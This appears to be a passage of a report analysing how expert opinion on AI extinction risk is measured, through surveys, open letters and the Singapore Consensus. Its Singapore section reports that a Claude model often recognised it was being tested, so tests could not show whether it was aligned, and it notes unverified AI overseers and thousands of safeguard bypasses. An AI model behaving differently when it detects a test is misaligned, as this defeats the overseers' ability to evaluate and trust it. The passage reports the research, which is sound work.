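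Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range. That is about ten times the 5% that machine-learning authors gave in 2023, and twice the 25% at the 2026 summit of people who work on existential risk. The added instruction probably raised the answers, and the answer options may have too, since only one was below 5%. But most of the difference must come from who attended, because people who choose to spend an evening hearing why AI will kill everyone don't represent any wider group.

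The median estimate afterwards was in the 60–80% range. About half of the audience, 89 people, answered both times, and of these, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but this group is too small to show a trend.

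This design can measure how an event changes opinion, which a single survey cannot. In this case, the audience heard mainly one side. Kestin raised counterarguments, but nobody on stage was there to argue that the risk is low, and some people may have felt they should give a higher number after listening to Soares. A lecture by a persuasive sceptic might well have lowered many of the same people's estimates. In the XPT, where each side had its own advocates and many participants had settled views, hardly anyone's estimate changed. The before-and-after numbers would look the same whether a group came to agree because it heard good arguments or because it heard only some of the arguments.

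### Can a good track record settle it?

The XPT weakens one explanation of the disagreement, that each side simply hasn't heard the other's case. Participants who remain far apart after reading each other's reasons probably have different but defensible starting points. Someone who starts from the fact that no technology has ever wiped out humanity will want strong evidence before putting the risk of extinction above a fraction of a percent, while someone persuaded that capable systems will pursue the wrong objectives will want strong evidence before going that low.

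The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, which gives little reason to trust one group over the other. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that AI models later achieved on three standard tests, while superforecasters had given only 9%, 7% and 20%.

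This is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more on the speed of AI progress. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on whether advanced systems turn out to be misaligned and whether people could stop them. The institute found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the XPT participants who worried most about AI and those who worried least. Most short-term questions therefore don't separate the two groups, which will get the same score for 2030 if they make the same forecasts for it.

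Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted others' answers, are no better a guide. The top scorers gave lower risks, and the top fifth of AI experts gave a median of only 0.24% for extinction by 2100, but that group was just five people. Superforecasters as a group scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom may know one another.

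Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' estimate over the AI experts'. The superforecasters' median implies a 99.62% chance that AI will not have caused extinction by then, and the experts' median implies 97%, so that outcome is only about 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' estimate.

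## The 2023 extinction statement and other signed letters

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement for which it had collected several hundred signatures. Those who signed declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside" dangers to society as a whole, with pandemics and nuclear war as the examples. The signers had very different estimates of the danger from AI, and they did not have to give a probability, a date or a reason.

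### How the center collected the names

The idea came from David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, who thought a single sentence could win broader agreement than a long letter. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also wanted it short. He said a longer text can bury its main message and "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Hendrycks hoped to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about which dangers were most serious or what to do about them. He told the *New York Times* that he had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

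The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives another purpose. Experts can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many shared that concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Researchers who keep quiet about their worries can learn from an anonymous survey that others feel the same, but they need a list of names to find out who those others are.

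The organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. According to Roose, the sentence then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed. Later signers had therefore probably seen who had signed before them. A junior researcher who sees Hinton's name on the list may sign because they agree with the sentence, because Hinton signed it, or both.

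According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center confirmed each signature by e-mail or personal contact. This should have kept out fake signatures like that of Charles Darwin, which pranksters added to the Oregon Petition. The public could also sign through a form on the website. In a 2024 copy of the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the form has fields for a work e-mail address, job title and affiliation, and a checkbox labeled "I am an AI scientist". Confirming a signer's identity by e-mail does not show whether they are an expert on AI.

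More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, including Hinton, his fellow Turing laureate Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. People from outside AI also signed, including a former president of Estonia, the podcaster Sam Harris and the singer Grimes, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The *New York Times* nevertheless described the whole group as people working in AI.

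The center labels each signatory as either an AI scientist or another notable figure. More than 20 of the 50 people at the top of its page are labeled notable figures, including Altman, Bill Gates, a member of Congress and several climate and nuclear experts. Another is Martin Hellman, one of the three Turing Award winners in the press release, who won his prize for cryptography. A count of AI researchers who signed should exclude such people.

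Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and then led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did any of Meta's leaders. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were not among the initial signatories either, though both had signed a more demanding letter in March. A week after the statement's release, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng published his disagreement in a letter to his readers, *Existential Risk?*, subtitled "I Don't Get It!". He also said that he respected some of the scientists who had signed.

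### What a signer agreed to

DW pointed out that the 2023 extinction statement leaves out what the risks are, how severe they are, how to reduce them and who should do it. AI researchers disagree most on these questions.

The statement's first word, "mitigating", covers any reduction in the risk. The trade press article *AI leaders publish desultory public statement addressing ‘risk of extinction’* asked whether it meant making extinction "a bit less likely", and noted that the sentence does not imply a pause in development. A signer could want more grants for alignment research, a licensing system or the closure of every large data centre.

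The 2023 statement doesn't give a probability for "the risk of extinction," so someone who puts it at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both sign sincerely. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, which is enough to justify listing the risk alongside pandemics. At 50% the figure is four billion, and a person who believed that might find the comparison with pandemics strange.

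The words "from AI" can also be read in different ways. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, take them to imply an autonomous system that goes rogue, and object that people using AI carelessly or maliciously would be dangerous much sooner. The literal wording could also cover such misuse. A signer worried only about misuse would want better security and access controls, and could consider alignment a minor problem.

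Finally, the phrase "a global priority alongside" other risks leaves unclear how urgent signers think AI is. Lazar and colleagues argue that a global priority should be both important and urgent, and that signers must therefore think AI is about as pressing as a war that could turn nuclear. Other readers could take the phrase to mean only that AI belongs somewhere on the list of priorities.

The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but two days after its publication he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction". He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and thought he was agreeing that the world should spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". The organisers surely did not expect this reading. Schneier admitted that he should have paid more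 attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

Schneier's name was still on the center's list in the 2024 copy, so anyone who assumes that everyone listed believes AI might cause extinction is wrong about at least one person. He may be the only one, since few people would misread a sentence this short, though even fewer would say so publicly. Readers learned of his mistake only because he writes a popular blog, and they can't use the list to find others.

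### Fewer words, more names

Organisers who want many signatures have a reason to leave demands out. Suppose that 90% of sympathetic researchers would accept any one demand, and that objections to different demands are independent. Then 90% would accept a letter with one demand, 59% (0.9⁵) would accept one with five, and about 4% would accept one with Hendrycks's hypothetical 30. In practice, someone who dislikes one regulation will probably dislike the next, so support would fall more slowly, but the loss would still be large.

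The drawback is that each signature carries less information. If everyone who puts the risk above 0.1% would sign, a signature shows only that the signer's estimate is probably above 0.1%. A text that put the risk at 10% or higher would have revealed much more about each signer, but hardly anyone whose estimate was 3% could have signed it. The center's choice was reasonable for a group that wanted to start a conversation, but it made the list nearly useless for finding out how large experts think the risk is, whether they expect alignment to succeed, or which policies they support.

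Michigan Public (2023) carried an interview with one signer, Scott Niekum, who runs a lab for safe and aligned robotics at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. His concerns ranged from AI's near-term effects on minority groups to long-term catastrophe. Another signer, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might act in time on AI. In these answers, neither man gave a probability or said how hard he thought alignment was, and a reader could not have guessed their reasons from the list of signers.

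### A numerator without a denominator

Calculating the share of experts who signed requires a denominator, and the obvious choice is the whole field. AI Impacts found e-mail addresses for about 20,000 people who had published at leading machine-learning venues in 2022. If all 350 of the first signers had been among them, which they were not, they would have made up 1.75% of the field. A critic could then claim that more than 98% of AI researchers had declined to sign.

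That would be a mistake, because most of the 20,000 had probably never seen the sentence before it was in the news. Signatures depend on how many people the organisers reach, how many of those agree, and how many of those who agree are willing to say so in public. Very different combinations lead to the same total:

| People reached | Share of them who agree | Share of those who agree and will sign publicly | Signatures |
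|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 70% | 100% | 350 |
| 5,000 | 35% | 20% | 350 |
| 20,000 | 3.5% | 50% | 350 |

The list of names would be the same length whether agreement was 70% or 3.5%. Even the 70% would apply only to the 500 people the organisers had reached, and the organisers began with experts they had reason to think would be sympathetic. The center's press release does not include the number of people who were asked and declined. If the organisers had counted refusals in their first round of invitations, they could have reported something like a response rate for that group.

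People have many reasons not to sign. LeCun and Ng disagreed. Others may avoid public letters on principle, as Schneier now intends to, or may work for an employer who would object. A missing name can therefore be misleading. Hinton did not sign the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Meyer writes that he was holding back from criticising any company while he still worked for Google, but an observer could have assumed he was unworried.

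The press release emphasizes the signers' eminence more than their number. It mentions the two most-cited computer scientists and several people who wrote well-known textbooks. For small groups like the textbook writers, the share who signed can be calculated. Seven people wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, and the release lists five of them as signers: both for AI, two for deep learning and one for reinforcement learning. Two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award had also signed.

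These proportions are high enough to make the concern hard to dismiss as a fringe view. But the center wrote its press release after it knew who had signed, so it could choose the groups that best supported its case. A writer with the opposite aim could have pointed out that none of Meta's leaders signed. A fairer test would first define a group, such as everyone who had won a particular prize in the last twenty years, and then ask every member.

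ESPAI went to a defined list of people some months later, so it is a better guide to how widely researchers hold the concern, though most of those invited did not answer.

### The letter asking for a pause

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023, two months before the extinction statement. Its signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They also wanted outside audits, more regulation and public money for safety research. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed at first, and the total later passed 30,000. Roose notes that few of them came from the leading AI companies.

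Because the letter's demand was specific, people could object to it for opposite reasons. Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign because he thought the letter was too weak and wanted a halt with no end date. The people who didn't sign therefore included both Yudkowsky and those who thought the whole subject was science fiction.

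Altman and Gates both signed the extinction statement. Meyer observed that its 22 words are hardly more nuanced than the pause letter, but they do avoid the contentious call for a pause. The two texts appeared two months apart and addressed the same general worry, so comparing them is the closest thing to an experiment on how many signatures a statement loses by making a demand. The comparison is imperfect because different organisations issued the texts and approached different people, and because events in between, such as Hinton's resignation, changed who was free to speak.

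In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi, who signed the extinction statement, thinks that the pause letter weakened it. For years afterwards, he writes, critics used the pause letter to claim that anyone worried about advanced AI must have wanted a pause in 2023, or must want one now, which is usually untrue. The people he describes had to answer for a text they had not signed, unlike Schneier, who signed one that contained more than he believed.

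### The letter asking for a ban

The Future of Life Institute's second letter, from 22 October 2025, is a single sentence of 30 words. That is eight more than the extinction statement, but it demands a ban on developing superintelligence. Although this letter was also short, the heads of the AI companies did not sign it. Futurism's *Steves Unite* listed Altman, Dario Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, among those who had not signed, though all three had signed the extinction statement. Musk, who had signed the pause letter, did not sign this one.

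Some people signed every letter and others only one:

| | Pause for six months (March 2023) | Extinction risk a priority (May 2023) | Ban on superintelligence (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steve Wozniak | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sam Altman | No | Yes | No |
| Dario Amodei | No | Yes | No |
| Elon Musk | Yes | No | No |

The table lists people who signed at or soon after each launch. Hinton and Altman appeared to agree when they signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Their responses to the proposed ban showed that they disagreed about what to do, a question the extinction statement had not required them to answer. Someone who refused to sign the ban may still think superintelligence could kill everyone, but oppose a ban perhaps because they expect it to fail in less careful countries or trust their own company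 to find a safe method.

The institute also sought a broader range of signers. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the first. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatures early on and called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of the left and right. This breadth is evidence that worry about superintelligence crosses political lines, but the total is weak evidence of what scientists think because it combines AI researchers with everyone else who signed. The signers want a ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus, and the petition could not show whether that consensus existed.

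### Letters from AI researchers in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the most direct successor to the extinction statement. They wrote that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

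The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety all signed. Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement, so in Meta's case, at least, the range of companies had grown.

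"Pace" is ambiguous here, as "mitigating" was in 2023. To pace something can mean to slow it down, to stop it for a while or to control its speed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) calls the language "notably careful and slightly vague". It quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to make sure that every company did so, because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

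Unlike the extinction statement's page, the letter's website lets signers add comments, which show how much their views differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote only of a "possible need" for ways to coordinate, and hoped that companies would start designing them without waiting for the government. Christian Ryan of Anthropic stressed the importance of American support for the freedom and prosperity of other countries. When the site showed 1,171 signatures it had 76 comments, so about 94% of signers had not commented. Those who comment probably hold stronger opinions than the rest. Even so, optional comments are an improvement that any organiser could easily copy, and a required multiple-choice question on each signer's preferred policy would be better still.

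Observers soon called the letter a consensus. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus on this point". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a "chilling consensus" among America's AI architects that development may soon have to slow. A list of signers cannot support these claims, but the letter is a better starting point than the 2023 sentence because its signers belong to a population that could be counted, since companies know how many people they employ. If 12,000 employees had been eligible, 1,324 signatures would be 11%, and if only 2,000 senior researchers had received the letter, the share could be above half.

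Employer endorsements complicate the comparison. Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter. An Anthropic engineer who signed was publicly agreeing with the company and its chief executive, which takes less courage than contradicting them, and some employees may have felt they ought to sign. An anonymous poll of the same employees, using the same text, would show how much the endorsement affected the result.

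Other letters from the same month show how easily organisers can gather names for different positions. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, 235 companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter in favour of "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI signed later and so supported both letters, which is not contradictory. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position. A government asking whether "the AI industry" favoured tighter control could have found a long list of names for either answer.

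Earlier that July, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and Nobel laureates had signed a warning about AI and jobs. *We Must Act Now* (beSpacific, 2026) presents it alongside a *Wall Street Journal* survey from the month before. Of the 16 leading economists in the survey, eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. Sixteen is a very small sample, and someone who expects no net loss could still sign a warning about disruption. But a reader who saw only the 200 names might have thought that economists agreed, while the survey, which counted answers out of a known total, found them divided.

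In September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote a paper together. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they warn that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors, and they urge governments to act. Co-authors take responsibility for a whole argument and have had the chance to change it, so each name on a paper is stronger evidence of what that person thinks than a signature on a one-sentence statement. However, far fewer people can write a paper together than can sign a letter, and authors choose one another even more carefully than organisers choose signers.

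### Were the executives sincere?

Many critics of the 2023 statement objected less to its wording than to the executives who had signed it. A warning that AI could end humanity also implies that AI is extraordinarily powerful, which is useful to people who sell it. Meyer thought the statement's lack of detail had attracted Altman and others because it exaggerated the technology's power without limiting what their companies could do. Lazar and colleagues added that the regulations these leaders favoured would strengthen the leaders' own position, and distrusted people who wanted to profit from fire and also be "trusted as the firefighters". Altman gave the critics some support that month by calling for regulation in general while threatening to take OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's actual proposals, a threat he then partly withdrew, as DW reported.

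A related complaint was that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about what corporations are doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. Lazar and colleagues argued that if signers think current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If signers think the danger is further off, the argument went, then inequality, surveillance and other present harms are more urgent.

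Hendrycks answered that societies can deal with several risks at once, and the press release says that addressing AI's present harms is crucial. He also argued that it is not too early to prepare, since few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19. That is a fair reply to the dilemma, because a danger ten years away is urgent now if the precautions take ten years. It is less convincing as a reply to Bender, who was concerned about attention. Officials have limited time, and a sentence about extinction signed by famous people will take up some of it whatever its preamble says.

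The charge of marketing cannot apply to most of the academics on the center's list, including Hinton, who had just given up his job at Google. But dividing the list into independent scientists and interested executives is harder than both sides of the argument tend to assume. Several professors also gave an affiliation with Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan are listed as professors at Berkeley, but by July 2026 they were signing *Pacing the Frontier* as vice-presidents at Meta and Google. Their later jobs do not suggest that they were insincere in 2023.

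The choices Altman and Amodei made in 2023 and 2025 are very weak evidence of whether they were sincere. They signed a vague warning but refused to sign a pause or a ban, as an executive who wanted only publicity would. An executive who truly feared extinction but believed that a pause would hand the lead to a more reckless competitor would do the same.

Testimony about what industry leaders say in private is more useful, though nobody can check it. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI honestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that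 executives and senior researchers often soften their language in the press to sound sensible. If he is right, their public warnings understate their fears. He is only one witness, and he was publicly accusing his former employers of acting irresponsibly, but he had no product to sell.

Amodei's signature on *Pacing the Frontier* is slightly better evidence of sincere concern than his signature on the 2023 extinction statement, because the tools he asked for could one day constrain Anthropic. Still, signing did not require the company to give up anything at the time. A promise to slow down under stated conditions, verified by outsiders, would be much harder to explain as marketing.

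### What the names established

Hendrycks told Roose that before May 2023, even people in AI commonly believed that only "a handful of doomers" worried about extinction. Enough counterexamples can disprove that claim, even without knowing what share of researchers worry. The signatories provided them, and included two of the three most celebrated researchers in deep learning, more than 100 professors of AI and the heads of three leading companies. After that, nobody could truthfully say that serious experts as a group dismissed the risk, although many individual experts did.

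Supporters sometimes claimed more than the signatures showed. The press release said that the coalition was "establishing" the risk of extinction as one of the world's most important problems, but signatures cannot establish how important a problem is. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, as saying the statement showed it was "commonly accepted that the threats from AI are real". LeCun and Ng did not accept this, and the organisers had not asked the rest of the field. The signatures showed that a large number of prominent experts were willing to call the risk serious in public at a time when many of their colleagues thought doing so would sound absurd.

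## The Singapore Consensus and other negotiated documents

A negotiated document could in principle record agreement in far more detail than an open letter, because participants can ask for changes to the text. The best-known example in AI safety is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which grew out of an April 2025 conference hosted by Singapore. The organisers published a second edition in July 2026. Both editions describe technical problems the contributors want researchers to work on.

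### How the organisers produced it

*Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) began as a consultation draft by a planning committee of eight academics: Yoshua Bengio, Tegan Maharaj, Luke Ong, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang. The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that Bengio chairs, and on research agendas from sources including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI safety institute. The organisers sent it to everyone attending the one-day conference on 26 April, attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries. The writers then revised the text several times in response to written and spoken comments.

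*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes much the same procedure for the second edition. The conference took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. The 14-member steering committee consisted of all eight original academics and six newcomers, who included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for leading AI developers), an official from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and three people from Chinese organisations.

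Most of the other participants in 2026 were also new. Only about 30 of the more than 100 individual contributors named in 2025 appear again, so a difference between the two editions doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

Neither edition's account of the process mentions a vote, a minimum level of support for including an item, or a check that every contributor approved the final text. Tegmark and colleagues write only that they designed the document to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". In 2026 Casper and Mindermann report a high level of agreement on priorities but concede that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research. They don't say how many disagreed or on which items.

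The list of contributors doesn't show how far each person agreed with the text. It names people who attended and gave feedback, so it could include both someone whose main objection the writers rejected and someone who suggested half a page of the text. Contributors also took part as individuals, so an OpenAI employee's name doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

The organisers could fix most of this with little effort. They already have the participants' comments and could publish them with the writers' answers, as the IPCC does. They could also send participants the final list of research topics and ask them to mark each one anonymously as a high priority, a low priority or not worth including. Readers could then distinguish a topic that 95 of 100 people supported from one that 55 supported and the rest only tolerated.

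### What the two editions cover

The 2025 edition has three parts. "Risk assessment" is research on how severe and likely an AI system's harms are, using tests, outside audits and forecasts. "Development" covers ways to specify how a system should behave, build one that behaves that way and check that it does. "Control" is about monitoring systems after their release and intervening when something goes wrong.

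In 2026 the writers added a fourth part, "societal resilience", on preparing society for the failures and misuse that safeguards don't prevent. The 2025 edition had a short section on this under "control". Casper and Mindermann gave it its own part because incidents of misuse had become more common, particularly cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes. They also added a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires.

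One of the two 2026 additions that matter most for alignment concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested and behave differently as a result. The 2026 edition cites the testing group Apollo Research, which examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Passing a test does not distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only because it has noticed the test. Casper and Mindermann call for tests that have fewer giveaways and are harder to game, and for closer monitoring during tests. They add that nobody knows how reliably future systems will recognise a well-designed test.

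The other addition concerns AI systems that oversee AI systems. Developers increasingly use their own models to supervise other models, and even to run safety evaluations, so people may struggle to understand the supervision, let alone check it. Much of the research on this concerns scalable oversight. The document identifies a core gap in that research, which is that nobody has verified that the overseeing systems are aligned. It calls for ways to verify this and for better measures of how far companies have automated AI research.

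The Singapore Consensus also warns that better oversight methods could help companies build systems too capable for people to monitor, and that developers might present work on these methods as safety research when it does little for safety. Several companies' alignment plans depend on scalable oversight, so this is one of the few places where the text comes close to taking a side in an argument within the field.

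### Agreeing on questions and agreeing on answers

Most of the agreement in the Singapore Consensus is about which questions to study, even where contributors disagree on the answers. For example, a contributor who expects AI overseers to fail badly and one who thinks today's methods need only a few years of refinement can both sincerely agree that researchers should study how to verify an overseer. The text has hundreds of references and dozens of research topics, but it contains no estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and seldom recommends one method over another.

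Agreeing on a research question implies agreeing that existing work hasn't settled it. Many of the firmest statements in the 2026 edition are about what current methods can't do. Casper and Mindermann write that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that attackers found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems in a single competition. They also consider it unclear how much practical value researchers get from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model computes its answers. Researchers with very different views of the future can accept all three points.

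A few statements are bolder. The 2026 edition warns that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years", but gives no probability. It also refers to "a broad expectation in the scientific community" that advanced hacking abilities will spread, causing disruption within months, but cites no survey. The writers may be right, but readers have to take their word for what other scientists think, which is the problem a consensus document ought to solve.

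Both editions leave the meaning of alignment open. They define it as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and note that people currently emphasise behaviour. Tegmark and colleagues say they make "no claims whatsoever" that their definitions are better than others. The 2026 edition attributes the emphasis on behaviour to the fact that scientists largely don't know which coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any. A researcher who thinks good behaviour is enough and one who thinks a system must also have the right goals could both accept this definition and still disagree about whether the same well-behaved model is aligned.

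The disclaimer is sensible, because arguing over definitions could have used up the whole conference. But it means the contributors agreed on alignment research without agreeing on what would count as success.

### Why competitors can agree on a list

Tegmark and colleagues attribute the cooperation to "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that companies or countries can share without losing much advantage. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. An accident at one AI company could turn the public against all of them, and no government gains if terrorists learn to misuse a model. This argument is strongest for tests and standards, and weaker for research that would also make a company's products more capable or reveal how it trains them.

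A list is also easy to agree on because adding one person's topic doesn't require removing anyone else's. A ranking is harder, and sometimes no ranking can satisfy a majority. Suppose three researchers rank interpretability (I), testing (T) and monitoring (M) in these orders:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | I | T | M |
| Researcher B | T | M | I |
| Researcher C | M | I | T |

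All three researchers would include every topic on a list of priorities. But two prefer interpretability to testing, two prefer testing to monitoring, and two prefer monitoring to interpretability. Whichever topic is ranked first, a majority prefers another topic to it. This version of Condorcet's paradox is an extreme case, and real researchers may agree more. Still, unanimous support for a list is very little evidence that its supporters could agree on how to spend a budget.

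The 2026 edition does set some priorities. A note for policymakers describes the research that "experts judge most urgent" in seven areas, from cyberattacks to loss of control. However, it doesn't rank the areas, and it lists at least six kinds of research for loss of control alone, so a funder who could afford only one kind would still have to choose.

### Who was in the room

The host and the committee limited the document to technical research on general-purpose AI, and excluded policy, before anyone else could comment. A participant who thought companies should stop developing stronger models therefore had no place in it to propose that. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, whose co-founder wants an indefinite halt, contributed in 2025 alongside staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The research agenda doesn't show how much they disagree about stopping development.

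The introduction also reflects the aims of a government that wants the industry to grow. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues wrote that safety research would help people "embrace AI with confidence" and leave "maximal space for innovation". Every contributor may have been happy with this, but any who weren't had little reason to object to the introduction if they liked the research topics.

Several committee members were already well known for worrying about advanced AI. Bengio and Song had signed the 2023 extinction statement, Russell had written the argument about misaligned objectives that ESPAI quotes, and Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letters calling for a pause and a ban. In 2026 seven people on the contributor pages listed the institute as an affiliation, one more than the combined total from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Neither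 Yann LeCun nor Andrew Ng appears in either edition. The organisers haven't published a list of people who declined, so readers can't tell whether either was invited.

A committee's first draft matters because commenting on a section is easier than removing it. A sceptic who considered loss of control a fantasy would have had to persuade the writers to drop the whole topic, while a supporter only had to leave it alone. If sceptics had written the first draft, supporters would have had to persuade them to add the topic.

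The 2026 contributors are still a varied group. They include staff of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, Ant Group and American AI companies, and officials or government researchers from countries including India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The document is good evidence that people on both sides of the US-China rivalry take these research problems seriously. But the organisers didn't try to draw a representative sample, so it doesn't reliably show how many AI researchers do.

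### A report that describes disagreement

The International AI Safety Report instead summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and which safeguards help. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Tegmark and colleagues count 33 governments backing the first edition, while Casper and Mindermann count 29 national governments backing the report in 2026.

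Because the report has to assess evidence, it can't avoid questions on which experts disagree. The 2025 edition acknowledged that its contributors still disagreed about AI's capabilities, its risks and how to reduce them. It found broad agreement that the systems of the time were not capable enough to escape human control. Some experts considered it implausible that later systems would do so within several years, some considered it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition again describes a wide range of opinion on this question.

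A government official learns more about expert opinion from that description than from a list of research topics. But "some experts" could mean 5% of them or 60%, and the International AI Safety Report's writers did not poll the field. A survey such as ESPAI provides proportions, but it includes hardly any of the reasoning found in the report.

The International AI Safety Report also explains why experts who accept the same evidence can still disagree about what to do. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may mean adopting measures that prove useless, and waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprotected. Two researchers could both put the chance of some danger at 10% and disagree about which mistake would be worse, without either being wrong about AI.

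The report and the Singapore Consensus are not independent. Bengio chairs the report and sat on both Singapore committees, and Sören Mindermann, who helped write both editions of the Consensus, listed the report among his affiliations in 2025. The report was also a main source for the Singapore drafts. The two documents therefore probably differ more because of their purposes than because of their contributors, and a claim that appears in both has not had two separate confirmations.

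### Asking experts to rate research areas

The Singapore Consensus and similar overviews don't explicitly rank research directions, as O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expert Survey*. Finding out which research experts think is most important requires asking them to compare topics, which the team did for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

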